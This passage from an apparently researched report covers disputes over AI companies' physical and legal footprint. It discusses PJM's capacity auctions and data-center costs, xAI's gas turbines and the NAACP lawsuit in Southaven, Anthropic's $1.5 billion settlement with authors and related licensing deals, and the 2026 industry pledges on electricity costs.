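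PJM's revised plan, submitted on October 29, would divide the cost by how much large-load demand grows in each area between summer 2026 and 2028/29. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10 (PJM, 2026).

This would shift more of the bill to areas such as Northern Virginia, but not directly to data centers. PJM charges the utilities and suppliers in each area, and state regulators decide which customers reimburse them. A household in an area with many data centers could therefore pay more under the new method unless its state has a tariff that passes the cost to the data centers. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM acknowledged in its original filing that the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers. States can use tariffs to determine who pays for emergency purchases like this one, though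 tariffs can't lower the capacity price.

The new plants would also be late. They have until June 2032 to start operating, four years after the start of the delivery year whose shortage they are supposed to fill.

By early November much of that shortage seemed to have disappeared. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that utilities had lowered their forecasts of large new loads and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW. The lower forecasts are good evidence for the manufacturers' complaint that earlier forecasts were too high, though they don't show that AEP Ohio's was. They also mean that PJM set the July price using demand that utilities no longer expected a few months later.

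PJM has a separate proposal for data centers that connect before there is enough power. New loads of at least 50 MW that haven't secured their own supply by June 2027 would lose power before other customers during shortages, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM would have to rely on utilities and states to make the cuts. This could interrupt an AI company's training or service on a few very hot or cold days, but it would probably cost the company less than waiting years for a new power plant.

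### Ratepayer advocates and the December auction

The next regular auction, for 2029/30, was due to run from December 9 to 15, 2026, with the price cap still in place. On November 12 Monitoring Analytics said the last four auctions had not been competitive, mainly because PJM had included forecast data center demand. It warned that the December auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs.

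Consumer advocates from Maryland, Ohio, Delaware, Illinois and Pennsylvania asked FERC on November 27 to postpone PJM's December capacity auction until PJM removed data centers from the forecast or FERC ruled on their complaint. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that PJM's board had already refused to delay. The board agreed that data centers were a root cause of the higher costs, but argued that buying less capacity would make shortages worse and that the price cap would stop prices from rising further. As of early December, PJM still planned to hold the auction, and FERC had not ruled on the request.

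*Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for residential customers, was among those asking for the delay. Ohio's tariff and its August order had not satisfied her. She had good reason to seek further action, because neither measure removed the fastest-rising cost.

The advocates still mostly want financial protection. The monitor proposes a separate capacity auction in which data centers would buy their own supply without affecting everyone else's price. If PJM adopted it and enough plants were available, the capacity complaint would largely disappear and the data centers could still be built. But in July there weren't enough plants at the capped price. Data centers in a separate auction might have to pay far more than $325, or wait for new plants to be built. The rule, though designed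 only to protect ratepayers, would then also slow the buildout, at least for companies that couldn't find power elsewhere.

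## Private power plants at data centers: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

A data center that generates its own electricity doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and its owner can claim that households aren't paying for its power. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter. In early 2026 Cleanview counted 46 data centers in the United States that planned to use it, totaling 56 GW, or about 30% of all planned capacity. Some of these power plants will probably never be built.

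The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and now calls itself SpaceXAI. It runs data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines, including dozens just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines gave xAI power quickly but led to lawsuits over air pollution and noise.

### Speed, and the cost of backup

Companies build private plants at data centers mainly for speed. A plant on the site can be running years before a grid connection is ready, and turbines on trailers are even faster. In Southaven, xAI had three of these turbines on site a week after it emailed the state regulator about its plans, according to *Complaint* (2026), the NAACP's lawsuit against the company. Large conventional turbines can take more than five years to arrive, which helps explain why a company in a hurry would use dozens of small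 ones.

Private power also helps the company answer ratepayers' objections, because a private plant can keep a data center from raising other people's bills. SpaceXAI says it wants to power its computers in ways that "reduce costs of energy for the American people", but a private plant probably wouldn't lower bills unless it sold spare power to the grid.

Even the more modest claim depends on whether the site is fully separate from the grid. A separate site needs no new transmission lines and adds nothing to the demand that sets capacity prices. But turbines break down and need maintenance, so the site's owner must buy spares or accept that the computers will sometimes stop. Many owners would prefer to use the grid as backup.

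Suppose a 500 MW data center runs on its own plant 98% of the time and draws on the grid for the other 175 hours a year. The utility still needs lines and a substation that can carry 500 MW. It also needs enough generation to supply the data center, unless it can refuse to do so on a hot day. If the data center paid only for the electricity it took, it would pay about 2% of a normal bill for much the same equipment, and other customers would cover the rest. A minimum demand charge like Ohio's makes the data center pay its share of the local wires.

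A data center can also connect to an existing power plant, an arrangement called co-location, but this doesn't add any generation. If a nuclear plant switches from supplying the public grid to supplying a data center, the grid loses that power, and capacity prices can rise as if demand had grown. In November 2024 FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected an agreement that would have let Amazon take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two utilities had argued that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers.

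In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write new rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. The rules would let a customer choose how much grid power it wants guaranteed and pay transmission charges on that amount, or take a service that PJM can interrupt when the grid is short of power. FERC also told PJM to limit how much on-site generation a large customer can subtract from its demand before PJM calculates those charges. That subtraction had allowed a data center with its own plant to pay very little for the grid it relied on as backup.

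The order should make companies pay more of the cost of backup. But it applies only in PJM's region, and state regulators still decide how to divide costs among retail customers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked FERC to consider national rules requiring large new customers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

### The first turbines in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data center there, Colossus 1, in June 2024. By late August the company had nearly 20 gas turbines on the site, with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. The turbines had no air permit, and county health officials said they didn't need one, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. They were supposed to power the site only until the public grid could. xAI relied on an exemption that let it run them for up to 364 days.

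The company eventually had up to 35 turbines there. It applied for a permit about six months after it started running them, and the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 on July 2, 2025. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none of the turbines had smog controls until then. The permit required the best available controls by September and expires on January 2, 2027. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that imaging showed 24 turbines on site when the county approved the 15. xAI later removed the turbines that weren't approved.

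The Greater Memphis Chamber described the 15 permitted turbines as "secondary emergency backup". So Colossus 1 has kept its grid connection, and what the site costs other electricity customers remains largely unresolved despite the turbines.

xAI was also spending money locally. It was paying $35 million for a substation and $80 million for a water recycling plant to support the city's utility, besides millions in local taxes, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The substation is hardly a gift, since xAI's own data center needs it. The recycling plant may ease worries about water, but neither project does anything for people downwind of the turbines. The NAACP and a local environmental group appealed the permit two weeks after the county issued it.

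### Southaven's trailers

Meanwhile, xAI was preparing a larger data center, Colossus 2, in another part of Memphis. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land for a power plant in Southaven, about a mile from the site.

On July 29 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) exempted the first turbines from air permits. In *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, Whitlock (2025), who heads MDEQ's air division, told xAI that the turbines counted as "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and as "temporary" because each would be there for less than 12 months. Whitlock also asked xAI to keep their emissions down because of the area's existing air quality, but didn't set a limit.

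xAI kept adding turbines. It had 18 by the end of October 2025 and 27 by early January, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. By May 2026 the number had reached 46, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. It was 57 in June and later 69.

In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the same site. Hundreds of people had turned out in February, and residents had complained of constant noise for months, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Opponents argued that the draft permit underestimated the pollution and left out the temporary turbines already running there. The NAACP and two other groups appealed in April.

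The table shows how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that forms smog, each plant could emit in a year.

| Plant | Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides per year | Basis of the emissions figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, permanent | 15 | 247 MW | 87 tons | Permit of July 2025 |
| Southaven, temporary, April 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | 1,700 tons | Plaintiffs' estimate |
| Southaven, permanent | 41 | 1,200 MW | 423 tons | Draft of the March 2026 permit, according to AI Directory |

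Both permanent plants come to about 0.35 tons per megawatt, while the temporary one comes to 3.4, nearly ten times as much. The comparison is rough because it compares permit limits with an estimate by people suing the company. But the NAACP also says that only 14 of the 27 temporary turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. If the figures are even roughly right, most of this pollution comes from the company's hurry and could have been avoided even with on-site power generation.

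Pollution controls wouldn't remove every objection, because the permanent plant could still emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of other harmful pollutants a year, according to xAI's application.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue a polluter if the government doesn't. Under the act, a plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a permit and the best available controls before construction starts. The plaintiffs say the Southaven turbines could emit almost seven times that amount.

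The case depends largely on whether a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source". The NAACP argues that the term covers machines that pollute while they move, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. The plaintiffs say the turbines weigh 200,000 pounds and are more than 100 feet long. They also say Mississippi's rules have no exemption for temporary use. The Environmental Protection Agency had confirmed in January that large gas turbines like these need permits.

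In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and have it dismissed (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*). It argued that the data center mattered to national security because the military uses a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Governor Tate Reeves also urged the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

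Judge Debra Brown let the department join on October 19 but refused to let it end the case. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her saying that Congress wanted individuals to be able to sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act". On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. xAI has lost its main defense, but she hasn't yet decided whether it broke the law.

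xAI has been able to keep the turbines running all the same. MDEQ said the ruling wasn't binding on it because it wasn't a party to the case. The NAACP had asked in May for an injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continues, and Brown had not decided that request when she issued her October 30 ruling. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

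Delay helps xAI because the temporary turbines may already be gone if the court takes until next summer to order a shutdown. Under an agreement with MDEQ, xAI has until July 2027 to remove all 69 of them as it brings the permanent plant into service. MDEQ has already given it five extra months to remove some of them because the permanent turbines are late.

Fines alone probably wouldn't have changed xAI's plans. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million for a full year, though the total could be higher if the court counts several violations a day. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in its Southaven operation, and a company spending that much could accept a $45 million fine in order to start a year earlier.

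The NAACP mainly wants the turbines off until xAI has permits and better pollution controls. The plaintiffs aren't asking for money for themselves, and civil penalties in these cases go to the federal treasury. Several NAACP members say in the complaint that less pollution would reduce their concerns, so xAI may be able to compensate them by installing cleaner equipment. But the NAACP also appealed both permits for the permanent plants, which suggests xAI would need to offer more than the controls regulators have required.

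### Noise, water and gas

Neighbors of the Southaven plant have filed a separate proposed class action over noise. xAI and SpaceX asked a court in July to dismiss several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, says she wears earplugs to sleep. Payments to households might satisfy some of these neighbors more than they would satisfy people who fear the pollution, because residents can judge the noise for themselves.

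A gas plant also leaves disputes over water unresolved. In Southaven, MDEQ found that xAI had started building on about 30 acres without the permits meant to keep dirt and chemicals out of streams. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Some of the temporary turbines also use purified water to reduce emissions, which adds to the site's water use.

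Private plants can also raise household bills by raising the price of gas, even when the data center has no grid connection. At typical efficiency, a 1.2 GW plant running at full power burns about 0.27 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or a quarter of 1% of US production. That is too little for most households to notice. But if all 56 GW in Cleanview's count ran on gas, the plants would burn around 12 billion cubic feet a day, more than a tenth of current production. Unless gas companies produced much more, people would pay more for heating and electricity, because gas plants often set the price of electricity.

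### Upper Sandusky bans data centers

In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a roughly $900 million project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a city of 6,600 people. It wanted to build a 150 MW gas plant on 46 acres and sell the electricity directly to a data center on 100 acres next door. Smartland said it wouldn't build or run the data center itself.

The private plant didn't stop residents from worrying about their electricity bills. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition and runs the nonprofit Farm Action, told Tom's Guide (*A town of 6,600 people*) that people wanted to know what the project would do to their bills and water supply. They had some reason to doubt that the project would stay separate from the grid, because Smartland had only a potential customer for the power and residents couldn't know whether the data center's eventual operator would also want a grid connection.

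Opponents formed a Facebook group of about 700 people and petitioned for a vote. On November 3, nearly 77% of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers within city limits. Other Ohio towns restricted data centers by similar margins, including 79% in Sunbury and 80% in Trenton, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The result therefore doesn't show whether the plant made the project less popular.

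The city could ban the data center but probably not the gas plant. Ohio law prevents local governments from blocking fossil-fuel power projects, according to Canary Media's *This Ohio county banned commercial wind and solar* (2025). In principle, Smartland could still seek state approval for the plant and sell its power to the grid or to a data center outside the city limits. After the vote, the company said it would take time to evaluate the result, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

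## Anthropic's settlement with authors and the licensing deals

The NAACP wants a court to make xAI switch off its turbines, and any fines would go to the federal treasury. Copyright plaintiffs can collect damages themselves, so an AI company can end their lawsuit by paying them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The first payments went out in late November 2026. But the settlement covers only past copying and did little to resolve the dispute over training.

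### Training on books and keeping pirated copies

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought print books in bulk, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. The *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says Anthropic wanted a central library of "all the books in the world" to keep "forever".

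US law allows some copying without permission if the use is "fair". Judges consider several factors, including whether the use harms the market for the original and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it makes something new from the work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup applied this test separately to each way Anthropic had used the books. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) quotes Alsup's summary. Training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use.

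Anthropic couldn't defend the library as training material, because it had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. Alsup also thought that pirating a book was "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a company used the copy for training and immediately deleted it. But the passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) shows that he didn't decide the case on that ground, so a more careful company could still argue the point.

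The authors had objected to Anthropic using their work without permission, but the ruling went against them on training itself. They could go to trial only over where the company got its copies. An AI company can avoid that claim in future by buying one copy of each book, and if it buys a used paperback, the author earns nothing.

### Why both sides settled

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. The class covered anyone who owned the right to reproduce a book that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, so it included publishers as well as authors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that Alsup came up with this exact definition himself. The final list has 482,460 works.

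Owners of registered works can ask for statutory damages instead of proving how much money they lost. A jury chooses the amount per work within limits set by law. Multiplying those limits by the number of works gives the range of possible verdicts.

| Basis | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Minimum for ordinary infringement | $750 | $362 million |
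| Settlement, before fees and costs | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The $200 minimum is for infringers who had no reason to think they were breaking the law. Anthropic would have struggled to claim that after using pirate sites, so if it had lost, it would realistically have owed at least $362 million. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the potential damages in the "hundreds of billions", which is more than the law allowed for this class.

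Anthropic paid about four times the $362 million because it couldn't know what a jury would do. If the only possible awards were the $750 minimum or the $150,000 maximum on every work, settling for $1.5 billion was cheaper on average as long as the chance of the maximum was above 1.6%. A jury could also have chosen an amount in between, and a tenth of the maximum would have cost $7.2 billion. In its appeal against the class certification, Anthropic complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

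The authors also faced risks. If the appeals court had broken up the class, each would have had to sue alone, and few people would pay a lawyer to recover $750, the most common award. They could also have lost at trial and received nothing. Even a huge verdict might have been overturned, because courts have suggested that enormous statutory awards to a large class could violate the defendant's constitutional rights. The two sides reached a deal in August 2025, about four months before the trial date.

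### What the authors gave up

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. Under the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), class members give up their claims about Anthropic pirating and copying the listed works before August 25, 2025, including copying for training. They keep all claims about anything Claude has written or will write, and about anything Anthropic does from that date on. For example, a novelist can still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of her book in 2024.

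The payment gives Anthropic no permission for future use, so it is not a licence. Under Alsup's ruling, the company doesn't need permission to train on books it buys. Authors can sue over future training, but they would probably lose before a judge who agreed with Alsup. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the case settled.

The lawyers also had good reason to keep the release narrow. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement between authors and Google over scanned books, partly because it would have released claims about future conduct. A judge could likewise have rejected a class settlement that also granted a permanent training licence.

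Apart from the money, Anthropic gave up very little in the settlement that it needed for developing Claude. It has to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it must keep them as evidence, but it doesn't have to delete or retrain a model. The company told the court that it hadn't used the pirated collections to train any commercially released model. One objector asked the judge to order the deletion of AI models, and another wanted to end training on scanned books. The judge replied that the settlement couldn't provide either.

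### Who gets the money

Martínez-Olguín had declined to approve the settlement in May because she wanted answers to objectors who called the payments a "pittance" and the lawyers' fees excessive, according to *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (Ars Technica, 2026). In July she cut the fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million. Some law firms have appealed, but only over the fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) concluded that an appeal of the fees wouldn't delay payments to the class.

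The first payments, about 70% of the total for each work, were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The novelist Courtney Milan said that week that she had received hers and that owners should get about $2,200 per work for now, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). Infobae expects the rest in early 2027, after Anthropic finishes paying into the fund. In August, Pawlak (2026) had reported a slower schedule in *Bartz v Anthropic*, under which the company would pay in installments through September 2027.

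Milan's figure fits the published accounts. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* had estimated $2,932 per claimed work, assuming the judge granted the requested fees. The judge's reduction of those fees adds roughly $195 per work, for a total of about $3,130, and 70% of that is about $2,190.

An author often gets only half of this, because the default is an even split with the publisher. For textbooks, the contract sets the split, and the author's share may be 10% to 15%, or $310 to $470. Vigdor's *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* reports that some authors accuse their publishers of trying to take part of their payment. April Henry, who has 22 books in the settlement, said HarperCollins claimed part of the payment for her first novel even though the rights had returned to her in 2007, according to NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are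 Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*. The money has thus created a dispute between authors and publishers who had been on the same side against Anthropic, though neither has to change its view of AI to win a larger share.

By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Anthropic said it was pleased, and the judge counted the claim rate as evidence that the class approved of the settlement. The rate is much weaker evidence that authors approve of what Anthropic does. Owners who stayed in the class lost the right to sue whether or not they took the money, and their unclaimed shares would probably have gone to other class members. In Lancashire, Susan Holliday warned against treating the high number of households that applied for Cuadrilla's payments as a sign of consent. Her warning applies even more to the settlement, since owners who stayed in the class achieved nothing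 by refusing the money.

### Who stayed outside the settlement

The 482,460 works are less than 7% of the seven million pirated copies. Many of the other copies were duplicates, but the class also excluded many books. To qualify, a work needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The class covered only downloads from 2021 and 2022, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025).

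Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked the judge to widen the class. Most of these objectors wanted to be paid too, so they weren't trying to stop Anthropic from paying. The judge refused to widen the class but noted that they could still sue. That right may be worth little, because a copyright owner who registered too late generally can't get statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss.

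Some authors did not qualify for the settlement because their publishers never registered their books. Macmillan admitted that this was "largely our mistake" and promised to pay its excluded authors what they would have received, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

Other owners chose to leave the settlement. The administrator received 350 valid and timely opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, or 0.4% of the list. L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that some of these owners hope to recover much more on their own. The 1,802 works would bring in $270 million at the maximum award of $150,000 each, but only $1.4 million at $750 each, less than half of what their owners would have got by staying. Several owners have sued Anthropic and other AI companies together, as a group rather than a class, and asked for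 a jury to set each award. In March 2026 Anthropic asked the court to separate the claims against it from those against the other companies, according to Writer Beware.

The class covered only books, so it excluded music publishers and news organizations. A group of music publishers is suing Anthropic for $3 billion, or roughly the $150,000 maximum per work, over more than 20,000 songs and other works that they say it pirated, according to Thubron in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. At the rate Anthropic paid for books, the same works would cost it about $60 million.

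### Later lawsuits and judgments

The plaintiffs in the songs case, filed in January 2026, copied the authors' strategy by focusing on how Anthropic got its material. Within weeks of the settlement, other authors had already filed proposed class actions against Apple and Salesforce over the companies' alleged use of pirated books.

Other AI companies have been slower to settle. When Martínez-Olguín approved the deal in July 2026, dozens of copyright cases against AI companies were pending, including those against OpenAI, Meta and Google. These companies now have a rough price for a pirated book, but they may reasonably expect to pay less. Anthropic faced a certified class and a trial in four months, whereas a defendant that prevents certification owes money only to the plaintiffs who sue it.

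In Meta's first big case, Judge Vince Chhabria decided in June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, that the company's use of books by 13 authors for training was fair use. But he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing books, and that these authors had failed to present evidence of this. No class had been certified, so his decision bound only the 13, and other authors could sue with better evidence.

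Courts reached different conclusions in several other 2025 cases. In February a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross, a legal research company that had copied a competitor's material to train a product that wasn't a generative model. Ross appealed. In November a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorized. The same month the photo agency Getty Images lost most of its case in London against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, partly because Getty had dropped its claim about training.

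James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told the L.A. Times that the fight over whether training is fair use is "yesterday's war". That seems premature, because two judges in the same courthouse gave conflicting reasons for their fair use rulings within two days of each other. But an AI company that buys its books is in a much stronger legal position than one that pirates them.

### Licences for news and music

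Some AI companies pay for permission in advance or settle a lawsuit by agreeing to a licence. They rarely publish the terms, so the sums in the table come mostly from press reports.

| Rights-holder | AI company | Date | Sum | What the rights-holder did about other AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's services | Its subsidiaries sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in October 2024 |
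| HarperCollins, owned by News Corp | Reportedly Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half of it for the author | – |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Continued its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and sued Perplexity in December 2025 |
| Universal Music | Udio, a music generator | October 2025 | Undisclosed | Continued its lawsuit against Suno, a rival generator |
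| Warner Music | Udio and Suno | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Dropped its lawsuits against both |

An AI company might pay for a licence even if it thinks training is fair use. A licence can provide paywalled archives, fresh news and the right to show passages to users. It also removes the risk of a lawsuit by the copyright owner.

The HarperCollins deal gives a rough price for permission. Authors could refuse, and those who agreed got $2,500 for three years. An author who splits the Anthropic payment evenly gets about $1,560, which covers past copying and gives Anthropic no permission.

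The music deals also changed the companies' products. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated when it settled with Universal, and Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones. These are bigger concessions than any Anthropic made, though neither company builds frontier AI. A music generator needs the catalogs of a few large labels, so each label has a lot of bargaining power. No single publisher has comparable power over the developer of a general model trained on text from millions of sources.

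When a rights-holder had sued an AI company, payment from that company ended the lawsuit, but generally not the rights-holder's lawsuits against others. Warner came closest to ending its litigation, because it made deals with both of the AI music companies it had sued. Universal accepted payment from one and kept suing the other, and its publishing arm is among the companies suing Anthropic.

Licensing deals didn't stop publishers from lobbying either. In February 2025, nine months after News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI, its British newspapers The Times and The Sun joined a front-page campaign against a government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. A publisher with a licence still has a financial reason to lobby for stronger copyright, because licences last only a few years and an AI company will pay more to renew one if the law requires it to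 have one. A household in Hazle, by contrast, would gain nothing financially from fighting a data center in another town once NorthPoint had paid.

But the lobbying is mostly about getting paid. The Authors Guild expects the Anthropic settlement to "foster further licensing". Its policy director, Umair Kazi, called licensing "a way to make sure that training happens legally", according to WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. He also wants copyright owners to be able to limit how their work appears in a chatbot's answers. AI companies could meet both demands and still build larger models. Authors who reject training on any terms, like the objector who wanted models deleted, would still object, but the organizations that negotiate for authors are not asking for training to stop.

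### Why a class release binds people and a town's deal doesn't

Anthropic's settlement also binds the owners of about 40,000 works who neither filed a claim nor opted out, so they can no longer sue over the past copying. A class action settlement binds class members who don't respond, provided that the court has arranged reasonable notice, given them a chance to opt out and found the terms fair. The administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential class members, and the notices that weren't returned covered 99.5% of the works.

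The court enforced the opt-out deadline strictly. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, tried to opt out in June 2026, more than four months late. The judge refused because the administrator had mailed him three notices and he had already asked his publisher about the settlement. She made exceptions for only two people: a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke, and the author's nephew and co-author, who said he had never received a notice.

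When Olyphant's council accepted $101 million, the borough gave up its side of a lawsuit, but residents kept their votes. ERCOR couldn't have bought those votes because, unlike a claim for damages, a vote can't be traded for money. Paying people to vote a certain way is usually a crime. The closest a developer can get is a contract that binds the next board, like the one in Stokes County.

By contrast, if a court certified the proposed class action over noise in Southaven, xAI could settle the legal claims of all the affected neighbors at once, including those who never replied to a notice. The settlement would end their past noise claims, but they could still fight xAI's next air permit.

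Authors also remain politically free, since the release covers lawsuits, not lobbying. Bartz called the settlement "an important first step toward accountability for Big AI's breathtaking theft". Rachel Geman, one of the lead lawyers for the class, said "This is just the start" in Lieff Cabraser's *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that the deal doesn't limit what authors can seek in other cases. The Guild helped the administrator find authors who were owed money, and it is itself a plaintiff against OpenAI. These are the most committed people in the dispute, and some earn their living from it. The organizations that can bring the next lawsuit are still interested, though many ordinary class members may well cash the check and lose interest.

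## National pledges and the votes of November 2026

A class settlement can bind authors who never answered a notice, but nobody can sign a similar agreement on behalf of everyone who pays an electricity bill or might one day live near a data center. In 2026 AI companies made public promises to these people instead. Microsoft published a list of commitments in January, seven companies signed a pledge at the White House in March, and OpenAI announced its own in November. By then voters had sided with limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

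| Pledge | What it covers | How outsiders could check it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 13 | Data centers it builds, owns and operates | Public rate cases, and regional water figures it promised to publish | Regulators, but only for terms they write into a tariff |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 4 | Data centers of the seven signatories | No audit or agreed method | Regulators, but only for terms they write into a tariff |
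| OpenAI, November 5 | Future campuses it owns and operates | Annual reports, noise studies, and water and electricity use at each site | Utilities and local governments, but only where they have a contract |

### Microsoft's five commitments

In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, Microsoft promised that its data centers wouldn't raise residents' electricity prices and that it would replenish more water than it used. It also promised local jobs, more tax revenue, and investment in AI training and nonprofits.

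Microsoft can't set its own electricity rates, so it promised to ask utilities and regulators to set rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. It supports a proposal in Wisconsin that would charge very large customers the full cost of their electricity. If regulators approve such a rate, Microsoft has to pay it, and residents no longer depend on the company's goodwill. The Wisconsin commission was still considering the proposal in March, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

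Microsoft's main water target is a 40% improvement in "water-use intensity" by 2030. Intensity usually means water used per unit of electricity, so Microsoft could meet the target and still use more water than before if its electricity use rose by more than two-thirds.

Microsoft also promised to replenish water in the same district where it withdraws it. That partly answers the objection that water saved 50 miles away doesn't help people whose wells are falling, but some of the projects restore wetlands, which return water to the ground slowly. Microsoft promised water figures for each of its data center regions, though heavy use at one campus might not show in a regional total.

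These commitments don't clearly cover buildings that Microsoft rents from developers. Hyperscalers lease a large share of their capacity, so the gap could be large.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House pledge on March 4. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) adds promises to make backup generators available in emergencies and to hire and train local people.

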